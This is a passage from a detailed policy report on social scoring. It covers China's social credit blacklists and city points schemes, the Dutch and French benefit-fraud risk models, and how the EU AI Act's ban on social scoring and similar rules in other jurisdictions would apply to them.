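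A readiness assessment would be a poor way to detect social scoring, because a country can be ready without complying. Trained officials, good networks and well-organised public data would improve a country's result, but would also help it run a scoring scheme. The impact assessment would work better, because an agency that used it honestly on a scoring scheme would have to consider human rights. But the agency that wants the system usually does the assessing. GPD worried in 2021 that an "ethical" assessment would distract governments and companies from assessments based purely on human rights law.

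The negotiators made this follow-up gentler than the experts had proposed. Under the 2020 draft, UNESCO would have published an index comparing countries' policies, which might have embarrassed some of them, but the adopted text has no index. The draft also included a provision that public authorities should open their impact assessments to the public, which the adopted text qualifies with "where appropriate".

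Russia argued that UNESCO should not evaluate countries and that both tools should be available only "upon request". Other delegations replied that they had already limited the tools to "interested Member States". UNESCO is therefore unlikely to assess a government that scores its residents if that government objects.

That leaves the reports that governments write about themselves. The Recommendation asks them to monitor their AI policies "credibly and transparently", and suggests options such as a national ethics commission or an observatory. Its chapter on monitoring doesn't require them to report on social scoring in particular, so a government could describe its AI strategy, training courses and new data protection law at length and leave scoring out. The IAEA compares governments' reports with its own measurements, satellite images and trade data, but UNESCO has no comparable system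 for checking what governments tell it about AI.

### Who is in UNESCO

The United States did not vote on the Recommendation. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, under President Trump, and followed the 2021 negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in July 2023 under President Biden. In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would leave again.

Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the member gives notice, so American membership ends on 31 December 2026. The United States used the same article to leave at the end of 1984, according to the official letters in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*. In 1995 the General Conference approved a change to 24 months' notice, which would have extended American membership to July 2027, but too few members accepted the change for it to come into force.

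The US departure from UNESCO changes little about the legal position on social scoring. The Recommendation never obliged the United States to act on social scoring, and the one-year deadline for members to submit the text to their national authorities had passed before the country rejoined. From January 2027, the American government will no longer have to report to UNESCO. It will also have no vote in the General Conference if the remaining members, including China, ever decide to negotiate a convention on social scoring.

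## What does social scoring look like in practice?

China has no system that gives every citizen a score, though many commentators assumed that UNESCO's members, including China, meant such a system when they rejected the use of AI for social scoring. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, explains that a single score for individuals was not part of the original plan. Officials have instead concentrated on digital files that record whether people and companies obey the law.

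The State Council, China's cabinet, published that plan in 2014 and set 2020 as the target date. China had suffered from contaminated food, fraud and unpaid court-ordered debts, and its regulators often failed to enforce the law. Under the plan, government agencies would keep and share records on people and organisations, reward those with good records and restrict the others. One official slogan was that anyone who broke trust in one place would face restrictions everywhere.

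Ministries, courts and cities then built very different things under the same name. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford University research centre's summary of a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, sorts them into four types:

- blacklists of people and firms that have seriously broken the law
- a government register of loans and repayments
- commercial ratings, in which technology firms use algorithms to predict who is creditworthy
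- city schemes that collect data on behaviour and combine rewards with punishments

Only the city schemes look much like the popular image of social scoring, and 19 of China's roughly 330 cities have one. The loan register resembles credit records in other countries. In late 2025 the central bank offered a one-off amnesty for debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) dating from 2020 to 2025. Debts repaid by March 2026 would disappear from people's records, according to Caixin Global's *China to clear small overdue personal debts from credit records* (2025).

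### The court blacklist

The Supreme People's Court has kept a public list of people who defy court judgments since 2013. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone loses a lawsuit, often over a debt, and doesn't pay.
2. A court decides that the person is evading the judgment and adds them to the list.
3. The Supreme People's Court publishes their name and part of their identity number online.
4. Airlines and railways refuse to sell them plane and high-speed train tickets. They also may not buy luxury goods or serve as a company executive.
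5. The court removes them once they comply.

The total on the list rose from 5.7 million in early 2020 to 8.54 million in December 2023, about 1% of the labour force, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's 8.54 Million Credit Defaulters Hit Pandemic High*. The total has since begun to fall. Global Times' *China reports strengthened crackdown on telecom fraud, corruption, and crimes against minors* gives the new listings for 2024, and Xi Danni's *Supreme People's Court: maintaining high pressure on dishonest behaviour* (2026, in Chinese) gives the figures for 2025.

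| Year | Added | Change from the year before | Removed after credit repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.46 million | Down 23.4% | Not given |
| 2025 | 2.34 million | Down about 5% | 2.67 million |

These figures count entries, and one person can have several.

The court justifies the list on the grounds that a judgment is worth little if the loser can ignore it. Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official, called trustworthiness "the foundation of a market economy" (Cao, 2026, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*). The court says 18.85 million debtors have complied under pressure from the list. That figure probably overstates the list's effect, because some debtors would have paid anyway and the court offers no comparison group.

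By mid-2018, the restrictions had stopped people from taking 11.22 million flights, according to China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018). But people can evade them. Cao describes a debtor named Gu who illegally bought plane and high-speed rail tickets, took 25 trips abroad and spent 300,000 yuan, partly on massage parlours and donations to video game streamers. A court convicted him of refusing to comply with its judgment.

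The list is harsher on people who cannot pay. China has no national personal bankruptcy law, so a failed business owner may have no way to clear a debt, and the travel ban can make it harder to earn the money to repay it. The spending limits also cover expensive private schools, so a parent's debt can affect a child's education. Some people on the list are not ordinary debtors. The investigative journalist Liu Hu found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had listed him after he lost a defamation case.

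The court now admits part of the problem. It said in its March 2026 work report that courts do not list debtors who really have no assets, and can give others a grace period if they are willing and able to repay. The report also describes local experiments with personal bankruptcy. A Shenzhen court cancelled one debtor's remaining debts after a four-year probation period, and courts in Xiamen accepted 11 cases in the first four months of that city's rules. These cases are very few compared with the millions of debtors on the list.

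### Scores for companies

China has a national scoring standard, but it is for companies. *Comprehensive Score* (2025), by Zumholz of the consultancy Sinolytics, describes a rating that combines a company's official penalties, blacklist entries, and tax and environmental ratings. The standard took effect on 1 June 2025, though the ratings still vary by region.

In spring 2026 China's State Council announced a national framework for evaluating company credit. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) says the framework will introduce unified rules for public ratings and help small firms borrow. Backer (2026), in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, expects the plan to guide the scoring of Chinese companies both at home and along their production chains. Companies can also apply to have bad records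 removed under rules that took effect on 1 April 2026 (CMS, *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism*, 2025).

These ratings cause less concern about human rights, since they mostly record whether a business has followed regulations. They can still hurt individuals, for example when a blacklisted firm loses its contracts and lays off its staff.

### How Rongcheng scored its residents

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, ran the best-known city points scheme. In the late 2010s the city had about 740,000 adult residents and a social credit office of eight people. The scheme had four stages.

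**Starting points.** Every adult, including migrant workers, began with 1,000 points.

Residents could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways, according to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*. They lost five points for a traffic ticket and could gain points by giving to charity, volunteering or winning an official award. In one village, people also lost points for littering or neglecting their elderly parents.

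The total determined a grade from AAA down to D. A traffic ticket would lower someone's score to 995, and an award for heroism would add 30 points.

High scorers got better terms on public bicycles and bank loans, and a discount on winter heating, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2018). Low scorers could face restrictions. The village gave its own rewards of rice, cooking oil and cash, and displayed residents' results on bulletin boards as red stars and flags.

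The village's information gatherer added up the scores every month on an old calculator and complained that she no longer had time to farm. In the city centre, a 15-minute drive away, few people on the street had heard of their scores. A score that people don't know about cannot change their behaviour much, though officials could still use it against them.

Liu and Rona-Tas examined a very similar scheme in much more detail. They gave the city a false name, Meritown, analysed its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. The rulebook contained 124 rules for rewards and 265 for penalties. Some of them show how the scheme put very different conduct on one scale:

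| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping to control the COVID-19 epidemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the epidemic | −10 |
| Tutoring privately while employed as a public school teacher | −20 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |

A resident who abused a relative could therefore get back to 1,000 points by volunteering. The rulebook mostly made no allowance for the intent and circumstances that a court would consider.

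Any of 71 severe offences lowered a person's grade immediately, however many points they had. A conviction for drunk driving took someone from AAA to B. Political conduct made up a quarter of these offences, more than any other category. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, a legal form of complaint that local officials dislike. People with the lowest grade, D, faced police monitoring.

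About two-thirds of the offences in the rulebook were already punishable under laws and regulations. The city used the remaining rules, roughly 90, to penalise conduct that the law did not. The rules also changed with local priorities, as the ones on masks show. Residents could appeal online.

The scheme treated groups unequally. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties but had only 6% of the opportunities for rewards, while urban residents faced 12% of the penalties and had 48% of the opportunities. Government employees could earn more points than other people, but their employer also watched them more closely. They could lose points for playing cards at work and needed to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion.

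Meritown tracked a wider range of behaviour than any other Chinese city scheme, so it is not typical, but it shows what a local government can do with very simple methods. It was not the only scheme to penalise complaints. At least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, which summarises a 2022 study by Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao.

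### What Beijing has changed

By the end of 2020, central officials in China had started to worry that cities were going too far and had told them to base penalties on law. MERICS reported in 2022 that cities had either ended the points schemes that went beyond legal requirements or made them voluntary.

On 14 November 2022 the Chinese government published a draft social credit law for public comment. In January 2026 NPC Observer's legislation-tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as not enacted. Without the law, the system rests on a patchwork of regulations and policy documents.

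The most important of these is a set of guidelines from March 2025, issued jointly by the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council. They contain 23 measures, and three matter most for individuals:

- Cities and departments may still rate individuals, but the ratings are meant to help decide whom to reward. Officials must not include private information or anything unrelated to credit.
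- Any penalty that reduces people's rights needs a basis in a law or regulation. Local regulations count, so a city whose province or own legislature agrees can still create one.
- Ministries will add blacklists for property, the internet, the job market and long-term energy contracts. People on the serious blacklists can lose access to government jobs, public funds and tax breaks.

The guidelines also call for credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online publishers. This supervision could be used to control speech, depending on what counts as a breach of trust.

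Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) notes that the new rules still do not create a universal score. Backer, who also translated these guidelines, thinks the original ambitions survive in a more cautious form. He says the attempt to build one comprehensive system failed because of rivalry between officials over data, algorithms and punishments. The number of blacklists is still growing. In July 2026, China.com.cn reported new rules for a list of seriously untrustworthy parties in finance.

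Individuals now have somewhat better protection from arbitrary local scoring, while the central government has made the blacklists more uniform and extended them to more parts of the economy. Much depends on whether local officials, who also wrote the earlier rules against petitioning, follow the guidelines.

### How much of this is AI?

The social scoring that governments run uses very little AI. Xu, Kostka and Cao found that most local systems shared data between agencies and made limited use of advanced algorithms. MERICS (2021) found that the social credit system depended heavily on human investigations, reports and decisions, which left room for personal and political influence. A court listing begins with a judge's decision, and the Rongcheng village kept its scores with a calculator.

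Commercial ratings rely much more on algorithms. The best known is Sesame Credit, from Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. A Sesame Credit score can let users rent things without a deposit.

China's most intrusive uses of AI are mostly outside the social credit system. MERICS warned that domestic security platforms had advanced rapidly with far fewer limits. A campaign focused on social credit could therefore miss the technologies that most worry human rights groups, such as facial recognition and predictive policing. UNESCO's sentence on social scoring also covers mass surveillance, which is closer to those systems.

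### What do Chinese people think of it?

Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, carried out the first large survey of Chinese opinion on social credit systems between February and April 2018. Her online sample of 2,209 people matched Chinese internet users aged 14 to 65 by age, gender and region. She reports in MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* that 80% approved of the systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Older, richer, better-educated and urban people were the most favourable.

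Her respondents were mostly judging the commercial ratings. More than 80% used one, but only 7% knew they were in a local government scheme. Even among the 43% who lived somewhere with such a scheme, only 11% knew they were part of it. Many of the commercial users had received benefits and few had experienced a penalty, so their approval is weak evidence of how they would feel about losing points for a petition.

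Censorship and fear of the authorities make the answers harder to interpret. Kostka accepts that some respondents may have given the safe answer, but points out that half of all respondents approved strongly. She also held 15 longer interviews, and their results matched the survey's. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that this made the researchers confident that people were not hiding their views. The interviews are only modest support for that, because someone afraid to criticise the government in an online form may be even more careful with an interviewer.

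A second problem is that even people who answer honestly may support a system because they have heard only good things about it. Xu, Kostka and Cao tested this in 2019 with 750 students at three elite universities. They randomly divided the students into four groups. One read about how social credit keeps order, for instance by punishing a drunk driver, another about a citizen punished for criticising the government, a third about both, and the fourth about neither.

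Average support for social credit was about 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression reduced it by 12%, or roughly 0.9 points, while learning about social order did not raise it. The drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media. Of 646 state media reports on social credit reviewed for the study, only 2.8% were negative, and a single sentence in one of them mentioned possible political repression.

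The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey because the randomly assigned groups differed only in what they had read. But elite students are unusual, and a drop of 0.9 points still left their average approval well above the middle of the scale. Censorship seems to explain some of the approval, but perhaps not most of it.

SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* summarises a 2022 study by Liu, which found that members of the Communist Party and others close to the state were less supportive of surveillance and punishment. This may be because they face more scrutiny and lack the power to avoid it, which fits the treatment of government employees in Meritown.

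None of these surveys included a representative sample of people on the court blacklist or of villagers with low scores. A rating can seriously harm the people it penalizes even if most of those who benefit from it approve.

### The Dutch neighbourhood checks

European governments have relied more on statistical models than Rongcheng did, and have used them on people who receive benefits. The models estimate how likely someone is to have made a false claim or a mistake, so that officials know whom to investigate. They are not presented as measures of a person's general worth.

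The Netherlands gave its system, SyRI ("system risk indication"), a legal basis in 2014. A city and other agencies could ask the social affairs minister for permission to examine an area, usually a poor neighbourhood. The law allowed them to combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts, benefits, education, fines and health insurance. A data agency replaced people's names with codes and compared the records with a secret risk model. It then restored the names of those who matched, and a government inspectorate analysed their records again.

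The result was a risk report, which meant that a person was worth investigating for fraud or another breach. It did not automatically stop anyone's benefits. The government could keep the report for up to two years and did not have to tell the person about it.

Dutch ministers argued that fraud undermines public support for the welfare state and that agencies can find it only by combining their records. In February 2020, the district court in The Hague accepted that detecting fraud was a legitimate aim but ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government would not reveal the model or its risk indicators, so neither residents nor judges could check whether the model was accurate or discriminated against poor people and migrants. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

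The court did not find that SyRI had harmed a particular person. Its objection was that nobody could find out.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A separate Dutch system did far more damage. In 2013 the public learned that a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system, and politicians demanded tougher checks. The tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, began using a model that gave each application a risk score. The model was trained on past applications and used details such as income and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored so high.

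Many families then lost their benefits while officials investigated. If officials found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded all the money back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Parents whose conduct they labelled deliberate or grossly negligent could not repay in instalments. Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

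The model was only one cause of the harm. Parliament had passed a strict law, the tax authority read it as all or nothing, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. A more lenient law would have greatly reduced the harm even with the same model. But the scores helped decide which families faced the strict rules first, and low-income and foreign parents were more likely to be among them.

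The tax authority also kept a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Many did not know they were listed, and some entries rested on little more than a suspicion. Officials used the list to refuse some people help with their debts and shared it with other agencies. These uses made it more like the Chinese blacklists than the risk scores were, although Chinese debtors can look up the court's list online. In 2022, the data protection authority fined the tax authority a further €3.7 million for the blacklist.

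### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has used a scoring model nationwide since around 2010. Each month the agency scores every household that receives benefits from 0 to 1, and the households closest to 1 are the most likely to be inspected. The scores cover about 32 million people, including children.

The agency built the model by inspecting several thousand randomly chosen households and finding which of their details correlated with large overpayments. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of two older versions, after a long effort to obtain it. A household's score rose if it had a low income, lived in a poor area, spent much of its income on rent or included someone unemployed. It also rose for some disabled people who worked.

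CNAF argues that a score only selects files to check, that staff make every decision, and that finding an error early saves a family from a larger debt. These points are reasonable, but an inspection is still a burden. An inspector may visit the home and examine bank statements, and payments can stop if the family does not cooperate.

The French case also shows why an accurate score is not necessarily fair. Poor families receive benefits that depend on income and must often report changes, so they have more chances to make mistakes. A model that correctly predicts errors will therefore flag mostly poor families for inspection, even if nobody intended it. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, arguing that it was discriminatory and used too much personal data.

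Even a fairly accurate model will wrongly flag many people, because serious overpayments are rare. Suppose 3,000 out of 100,000 households were seriously overpaid. A model finds 60% of them, or 1,800, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 97,000, or 4,850.

1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 4,850) = 27%

Nearly three-quarters of the flagged households would have done nothing seriously wrong. These families lose some time and privacy if officials treat the score as a reason to look at a file, but they can lose their income if officials treat it as evidence of guilt, as many did in the Dutch childcare affair.

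## What would a ban on social scoring cover, and what would it leave out?

Whether the Dutch and French benefit models count as social scoring depends on the definition, and UNESCO's Recommendation doesn't give one. The most detailed definition in force is in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act, a provision that has applied since 2 February 2025.

Two days after that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidance with worked examples in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. National regulators will probably follow the guidelines until the court does so.

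### What makes a score illegal

Article 5(1)(c) prohibits companies and public bodies from selling, supplying or using a scoring system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It is an AI system.
2. It evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time.
3. It does so on the basis of their social behaviour or their personal characteristics.
4. The resulting score leads to worse treatment of a person or group.
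5. That treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from the data it receives how to produce its output. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that deducts five points for every traffic ticket is therefore probably not an AI system under the Act, although it might be under UNESCO's looser description.

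The condition about time excludes one-off grades from a single setting. The Commission's example of a system that could meet it uses cameras and motion sensors to follow migrants in a refugee camp over time, and software assesses which of them might abscond.

Social behaviour covers almost anything people do around others, including volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, address, health and type of car, even if software has only inferred or predicted them. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so a tax office that labels parents with "gross negligence" is scoring them.

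The Commission also interprets worse treatment broadly. Singling someone out for an extra inspection is enough, even if the inspection does no damage. Rewards can count too, because giving some people priority for housing pushes others down the list. Under China's 2025 guidelines, cities should use ratings of individuals mainly for rewards, but an EU-style ban could still cover those ratings.

A great deal of ordinary scoring meets the first four conditions, so most arguments will be about the fifth. The Commission illustrates it with pairs of similar cases:

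| Who does the scoring | Prohibited | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Sets life insurance prices using unrelated spending data from a bank | Charges drivers more when a device in the car shows that they speed |
| Lender | Decides on a home loan using unrelated personal characteristics | Uses income, expenses and debts |
| Benefits agency | Estimates fraud from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media | Uses lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit |

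The allowed cases also have to be proportionate. An insurer could not triple a premium because a driver had exceeded the limit once.

Disproportionate treatment is illegal even when the data is relevant. In one of the Commission's examples, a public agency scores families to find children at risk, using data on the parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour across many settings. Officials then take children away from some families over minor lapses such as missed doctor's appointments or traffic fines.

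### Why companies are covered

The ban in the Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act covered only scores of "trustworthiness" produced by public authorities or on their behalf. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the draft for not defining that word. People might call someone untrustworthy for acting in bad faith, breaking promises or being bad at a task, so many kinds of score could have qualified.

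*The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reports that Smuha and colleagues recommended in 2021 that the ban also cover private companies. The final text covers them and drops the word "trustworthiness". Legislators argued much less about social scoring than about live facial recognition, and made only one major amendment to the Commission's proposed ban, according to *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era*.

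Extending the ban from governments to companies matters because a company's score can shut someone out of housing, credit or insurance as effectively as a city's can. It also makes the ban harder to apply, because companies routinely rate their customers for reasons most people accept, while governments seldom need to rate a person's whole life.

### Six cases

The table applies the conditions to six kinds of scoring, as if each took place in the EU.

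| Case | Does the ban apply? | Main reason | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score like Rongcheng's | Only if AI plays an important part in the score | Minor conduct in many parts of life affects loans and services | Doubtful |
| Court blacklist kept by hand | No | A judge decides, without an AI system | Clear |
| Welfare fraud score | Depends on the data and the penalty | Relevant data is allowed, unrelated data is not | Doubtful |
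| Credit score | Usually not | Lenders use financial data for a financial decision | Fairly clear |
| Platform's user rating | Usually not | It averages marks that customers gave | Fairly clear |
| Police risk score | Usually not | The guidelines allow relevant data from many contexts | Doubtful |

**The Rongcheng score.** The Commission gives a very similar example of illegal scoring, in which an imaginary city uses AI to rate its residents' trustworthiness. It marks them down for volunteering too little, returning library books late or putting rubbish out on the wrong day. Low scorers lose benefits and come under closer surveillance. But the village near Rongcheng used a calculator, and a computer that applied Rongcheng's written rules would probably not be AI either. The EU's ban might therefore not have covered the scheme that many people picture when they hear "social scoring".

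If the city added facial recognition to catch people crossing on a red light, the ban might then cover the scheme. The AI would still have to affect the final score enough, and a single camera might not do so in a scheme with hundreds of rules.

**The court blacklist** involves no AI, so the other conditions need not be considered. If a court let software choose whom to list, the court would have to show that a travel ban was a proportionate response to an unpaid debt. That would be much easier to show if the debtor was hiding money than if the debtor had none.

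The welfare fraud score in the Dutch childcare affair is the easier of the two European examples to classify. The Commission describes a very similar scheme and treats it as illegal on both grounds, because it uses unrelated data and imposes excessive penalties.

The French family benefits score is harder to classify, and a court could reasonably decide the case either way. Income, rent and employment are plainly relevant to benefits that depend on them, and the immediate result is an inspection, not a penalty. The agency would have more trouble explaining why the score rose for some disabled people who worked.

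An ordinary credit score stays outside the ban as long as it uses relevant financial data and follows consumer protection law. It could become illegal if the lender added data about a customer's friends or hobbies.

Passengers who rate a driver on a ride-hailing platform are judging the driver themselves, and the platform only adds up their ratings. The company is classifying the driver itself if its software combines those ratings with other information to do so. Even then, a ban would let the company remove a dangerous driver from its own service, because the data and the penalty would belong to the same context.

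**The police risk score.** Police may combine information about people's behaviour in different settings if it is relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime and the consequences are proportionate. A neighbouring provision, Article 5(1)(d), prohibits them from using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. A score based on previous convictions could therefore be legal, but one based only on poverty and temperament would not be. Most real systems probably mix the two kinds of information, so their legality is doubtful.

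### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU Court's most important ruling on scores came before the AI Act. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people with similar characteristics. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general explanation but kept the details secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

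On 7 December 2023 the court rejected that argument. It ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the agency could have said that the bank made the decision, even when the bank simply followed the score. The GDPR generally forbids significant decisions made by software alone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws.

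The Commission applies similar reasoning to the ban on social scoring, though the judgment was not about that ban. A score can be illegal even if one organisation produces it and another uses it. A city that bought trustworthiness ratings from a private company could not avoid the ban by arguing that it had not calculated them itself.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a March 2026 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, also draws on a later case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In that case, the court held that people are entitled to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated score. The EU's consumer credit rules also keep data from social networks out of credit assessments. People with a bad credit score will therefore usually get more help from these laws than from the social scoring ban, which does not apply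 to most credit scores.

### What the ban leaves out

The largest gap is scoring without AI. Dutch tax officials could have kept their list of suspected fraudsters on paper and done the same harm. Data protection law did apply to the list, and FPF notes that the Dutch regulator found the list had no legal basis or sufficiently defined purpose. A worldwide ban that copied the AI Act would not include those protections, because they are in a different law.

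A government might respond to such a ban by going back to simpler software that applies fixed rules. This would be some improvement, because residents can understand and challenge fixed rules more easily than a statistical model, but people could still lose their train tickets over a late tax payment.

Scoring within a single area of life is also easier to defend. If a housing agency rates tenants only on their behaviour as tenants, and uses the rating only for housing, nobody can say it has moved the data to an unrelated context. A tenant could still argue that the penalty was disproportionate, which is a good argument against an eviction over two noise complaints but a weaker one against a slightly longer wait for a bigger flat.

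The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. A system that also served the ordinary police or a benefits office would have to comply. The same exemption would be much more dangerous in a country that treats peaceful protest as a security threat. Under such an exemption, Meritown, the Chinese city that deducted points for petitions, might have moved that part of its scheme to a security department.

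The ban protects only people and groups of people, so it generally doesn't cover ratings of firms. Most of China's national scoring standard falls outside it because the standard rates companies. The European Commission makes an exception when a firm's score combines judgements of its employees and directly affects them. A factory could not avoid the ban by giving each workshop a behaviour score and cutting the pay of everyone there when the score fell.

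A score that only advises an official is not exempt. The ban applies if the AI's output plays "a sufficiently important role" in the decision, so merely having an official sign each letter is no defence. That role depends on how much weight officials give the score. If they agree with it 98 times out of 100, a regulator could suspect that the score is determining the decisions, though officials might agree because the scores are right. The agency using the score would have to prove its case, because the Commission expects suppliers and users to show regulators that a score is justified and relies on relevant data.

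Finally, the ban does not cover exports. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine rights groups, objects that European companies can still develop systems that are illegal to sell in the EU and export them. This omission is awkward for anyone who wants a worldwide ban, because the EU would be asking other governments to give up something that its own companies may supply.

### Has anyone enforced it?

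By March 2026, more than a year after the ban took effect, regulators had not announced any action over social scoring, according to FPF.

National authorities gained the legal power to punish violations only in August 2025, and some countries were late in setting up a regulator. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the prohibitions in earnest on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

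Denmark has moved faster than most countries. *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, a guide from the Danish digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), explains that the agency enforces the rules on social scoring, manipulation and emotion recognition, while the data protection authority enforces those on crime prediction. In September 2026 the digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI. The inspections covered telemarketing, among other industries, which is very different from a city scoring its residents.

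The maximum fine is €35 million, or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million. Each EU country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies, so the penalty could be weakest for the governments and cities that the ban was originally meant to restrain.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the rule on social scoring. It added two other prohibitions to Article 5, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. These began to apply in December 2026, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced.

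The Omnibus made a more important change for scoring when it postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Many credit scores and benefit systems fall into this category. They are legal but come with duties such as keeping records, checking for errors and having a person supervise. The European Commission thought that meeting these duties would help keep a legal score from becoming a prohibited one.

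EDRi warns that suppliers now have an incentive to sell their systems before the deadline, because a system already on the market may avoid the duties unless its maker changes it substantially. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. Until then, an agency that uses a dubious fraud-scoring system must still obey the ban and the GDPR, but it lacks much of the paperwork that would help an inspector check whether it complies.

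### How other countries word their bans

Texas bans social scoring only by public bodies. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU article but applies only if the body intends to assign a social score. The ban covers bad treatment in a context unrelated to the original behavior, disproportionate treatment, and violations of constitutional or other legal rights.

The social scoring ban in the AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would also apply only to the state, and it is narrower. It would prohibit public authorities from illegitimately or disproportionately ranking people by social behaviour or personality through a "universal score" that decides access to goods, services and public programmes.

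| Rule | Who must obey | What kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft of 2021 | Public authorities and those acting for them | Trustworthiness score |
| EU AI Act | Everyone | Any score that meets the five conditions |
| Texas | Public bodies | Score they intend as a social score |
| Brazil's bill | Public authorities | Universal score for access to goods and services |

An AI-run version of the Rongcheng scheme would probably break all four rules. The French benefits score would almost certainly be legal under Brazil's rule, since it predicts one kind of error and is not universal. In Texas, an agency could say that it intended to find overpayments, not to assign social scores. The intent requirement makes it easier for honest officials to know whether they are complying, but it also gives dishonest officials an easy excuse.

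One argument for banning only scoring by states is that people can change their bank, at least in principle, but not their tax office. Such a ban would also be shorter, and companies would have less reason to lobby against it. But it would not cover the insurers and credit agencies in the Commission's examples, or private ratings such as China's Sesame Credit. It would also need a clause on purchased scores, because officials could otherwise buy from a company scores they may not produce themselves.

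Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025, prohibits social scoring in wording close to the EU's. Kazakhstan has also joined the Chinese-led WAICO, so at least one government outside the usual group of Western democracies accepts such a ban. How Kazakhstan applies the ban will be more informative than the text. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, contains no list of prohibited uses.

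### Is the ban too vague?

Anyone applying Article 5(1)(c) must decide what is "unrelated", "unjustified" or "disproportionate". *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, calls the Commission's reading of the prohibitions notably broad and warns companies that each case needs its own assessment. This leaves companies uncertain about what is banned, even though they risk fines of up to 7% of turnover.

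The guidelines do not always make clear what the ban covers. They say that it could cover scores that move people up or down the list for resettlement. A few pages later, they say that it does not affect AI systems that use data on refugees' behaviour in camps to decide on resettlement or employment, because that data is relevant, provided that officials follow migration law. A lawyer could quote the first passage to argue that a resettlement score is banned, or the second to argue that it is allowed. It is also hard to see why obeying camp rules is a good guide to who should get a job.

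But European judges are used to this kind of language. They have applied proportionality tests to police searches, taxes and planning rules for decades, and people have learned from the decisions roughly what to expect. Vague words also make evasion harder. If the law prohibited only scores that combined five or more kinds of data, companies would soon evade it by selling systems that used four.

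The vagueness is more worrying in an exception. The Act's preamble protects lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose under EU or national law, so a parliament could try to legalise a scoring scheme by passing a law for it. Within the EU, judges can set aside national laws that violate EU law or fundamental rights. In a country without independent courts, the same exception could defeat the ban. In China, even a local regulation can authorise a penalty.

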